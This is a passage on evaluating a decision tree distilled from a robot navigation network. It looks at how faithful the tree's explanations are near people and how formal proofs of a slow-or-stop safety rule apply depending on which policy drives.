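The tree fails as an explanation of the network. Under the 95 per cent requirement, a reader who predicts the network's action from the tree should be wrong at most once in 20 steps, but the error rate near people is more than twice that. The tree also completes 16 of the 40 trips on which the network fails. Those trips raise its return and make it a better replacement, but anyone using the tree to look for the network's weaknesses would miss those failures. The tree might still explain how the network drives when no people are nearby, where agreement is about 97 per cent.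 The evaluator should test that narrower claim on new trips, because it was chosen after seeing these results. Refitting the tree on fresh episodes would also show whether its explanations are consistent.

For verification, what to measure depends on which policy will drive the robot. If the tree drives, the proof applies to it, provided the solver's model is correct, and agreement with the network does not matter. If the network drives, a single state in which it neither slows nor stops shows that the proven rule does not hold for it, and the evaluator found 300 such states. The 12 per cent disagreement near people would not have shown whether the network obeys the rule, because one policy may slow down where the other stops, and both actions are allowed. Even a sample with no violations would not prove that the network always obeys the rule.
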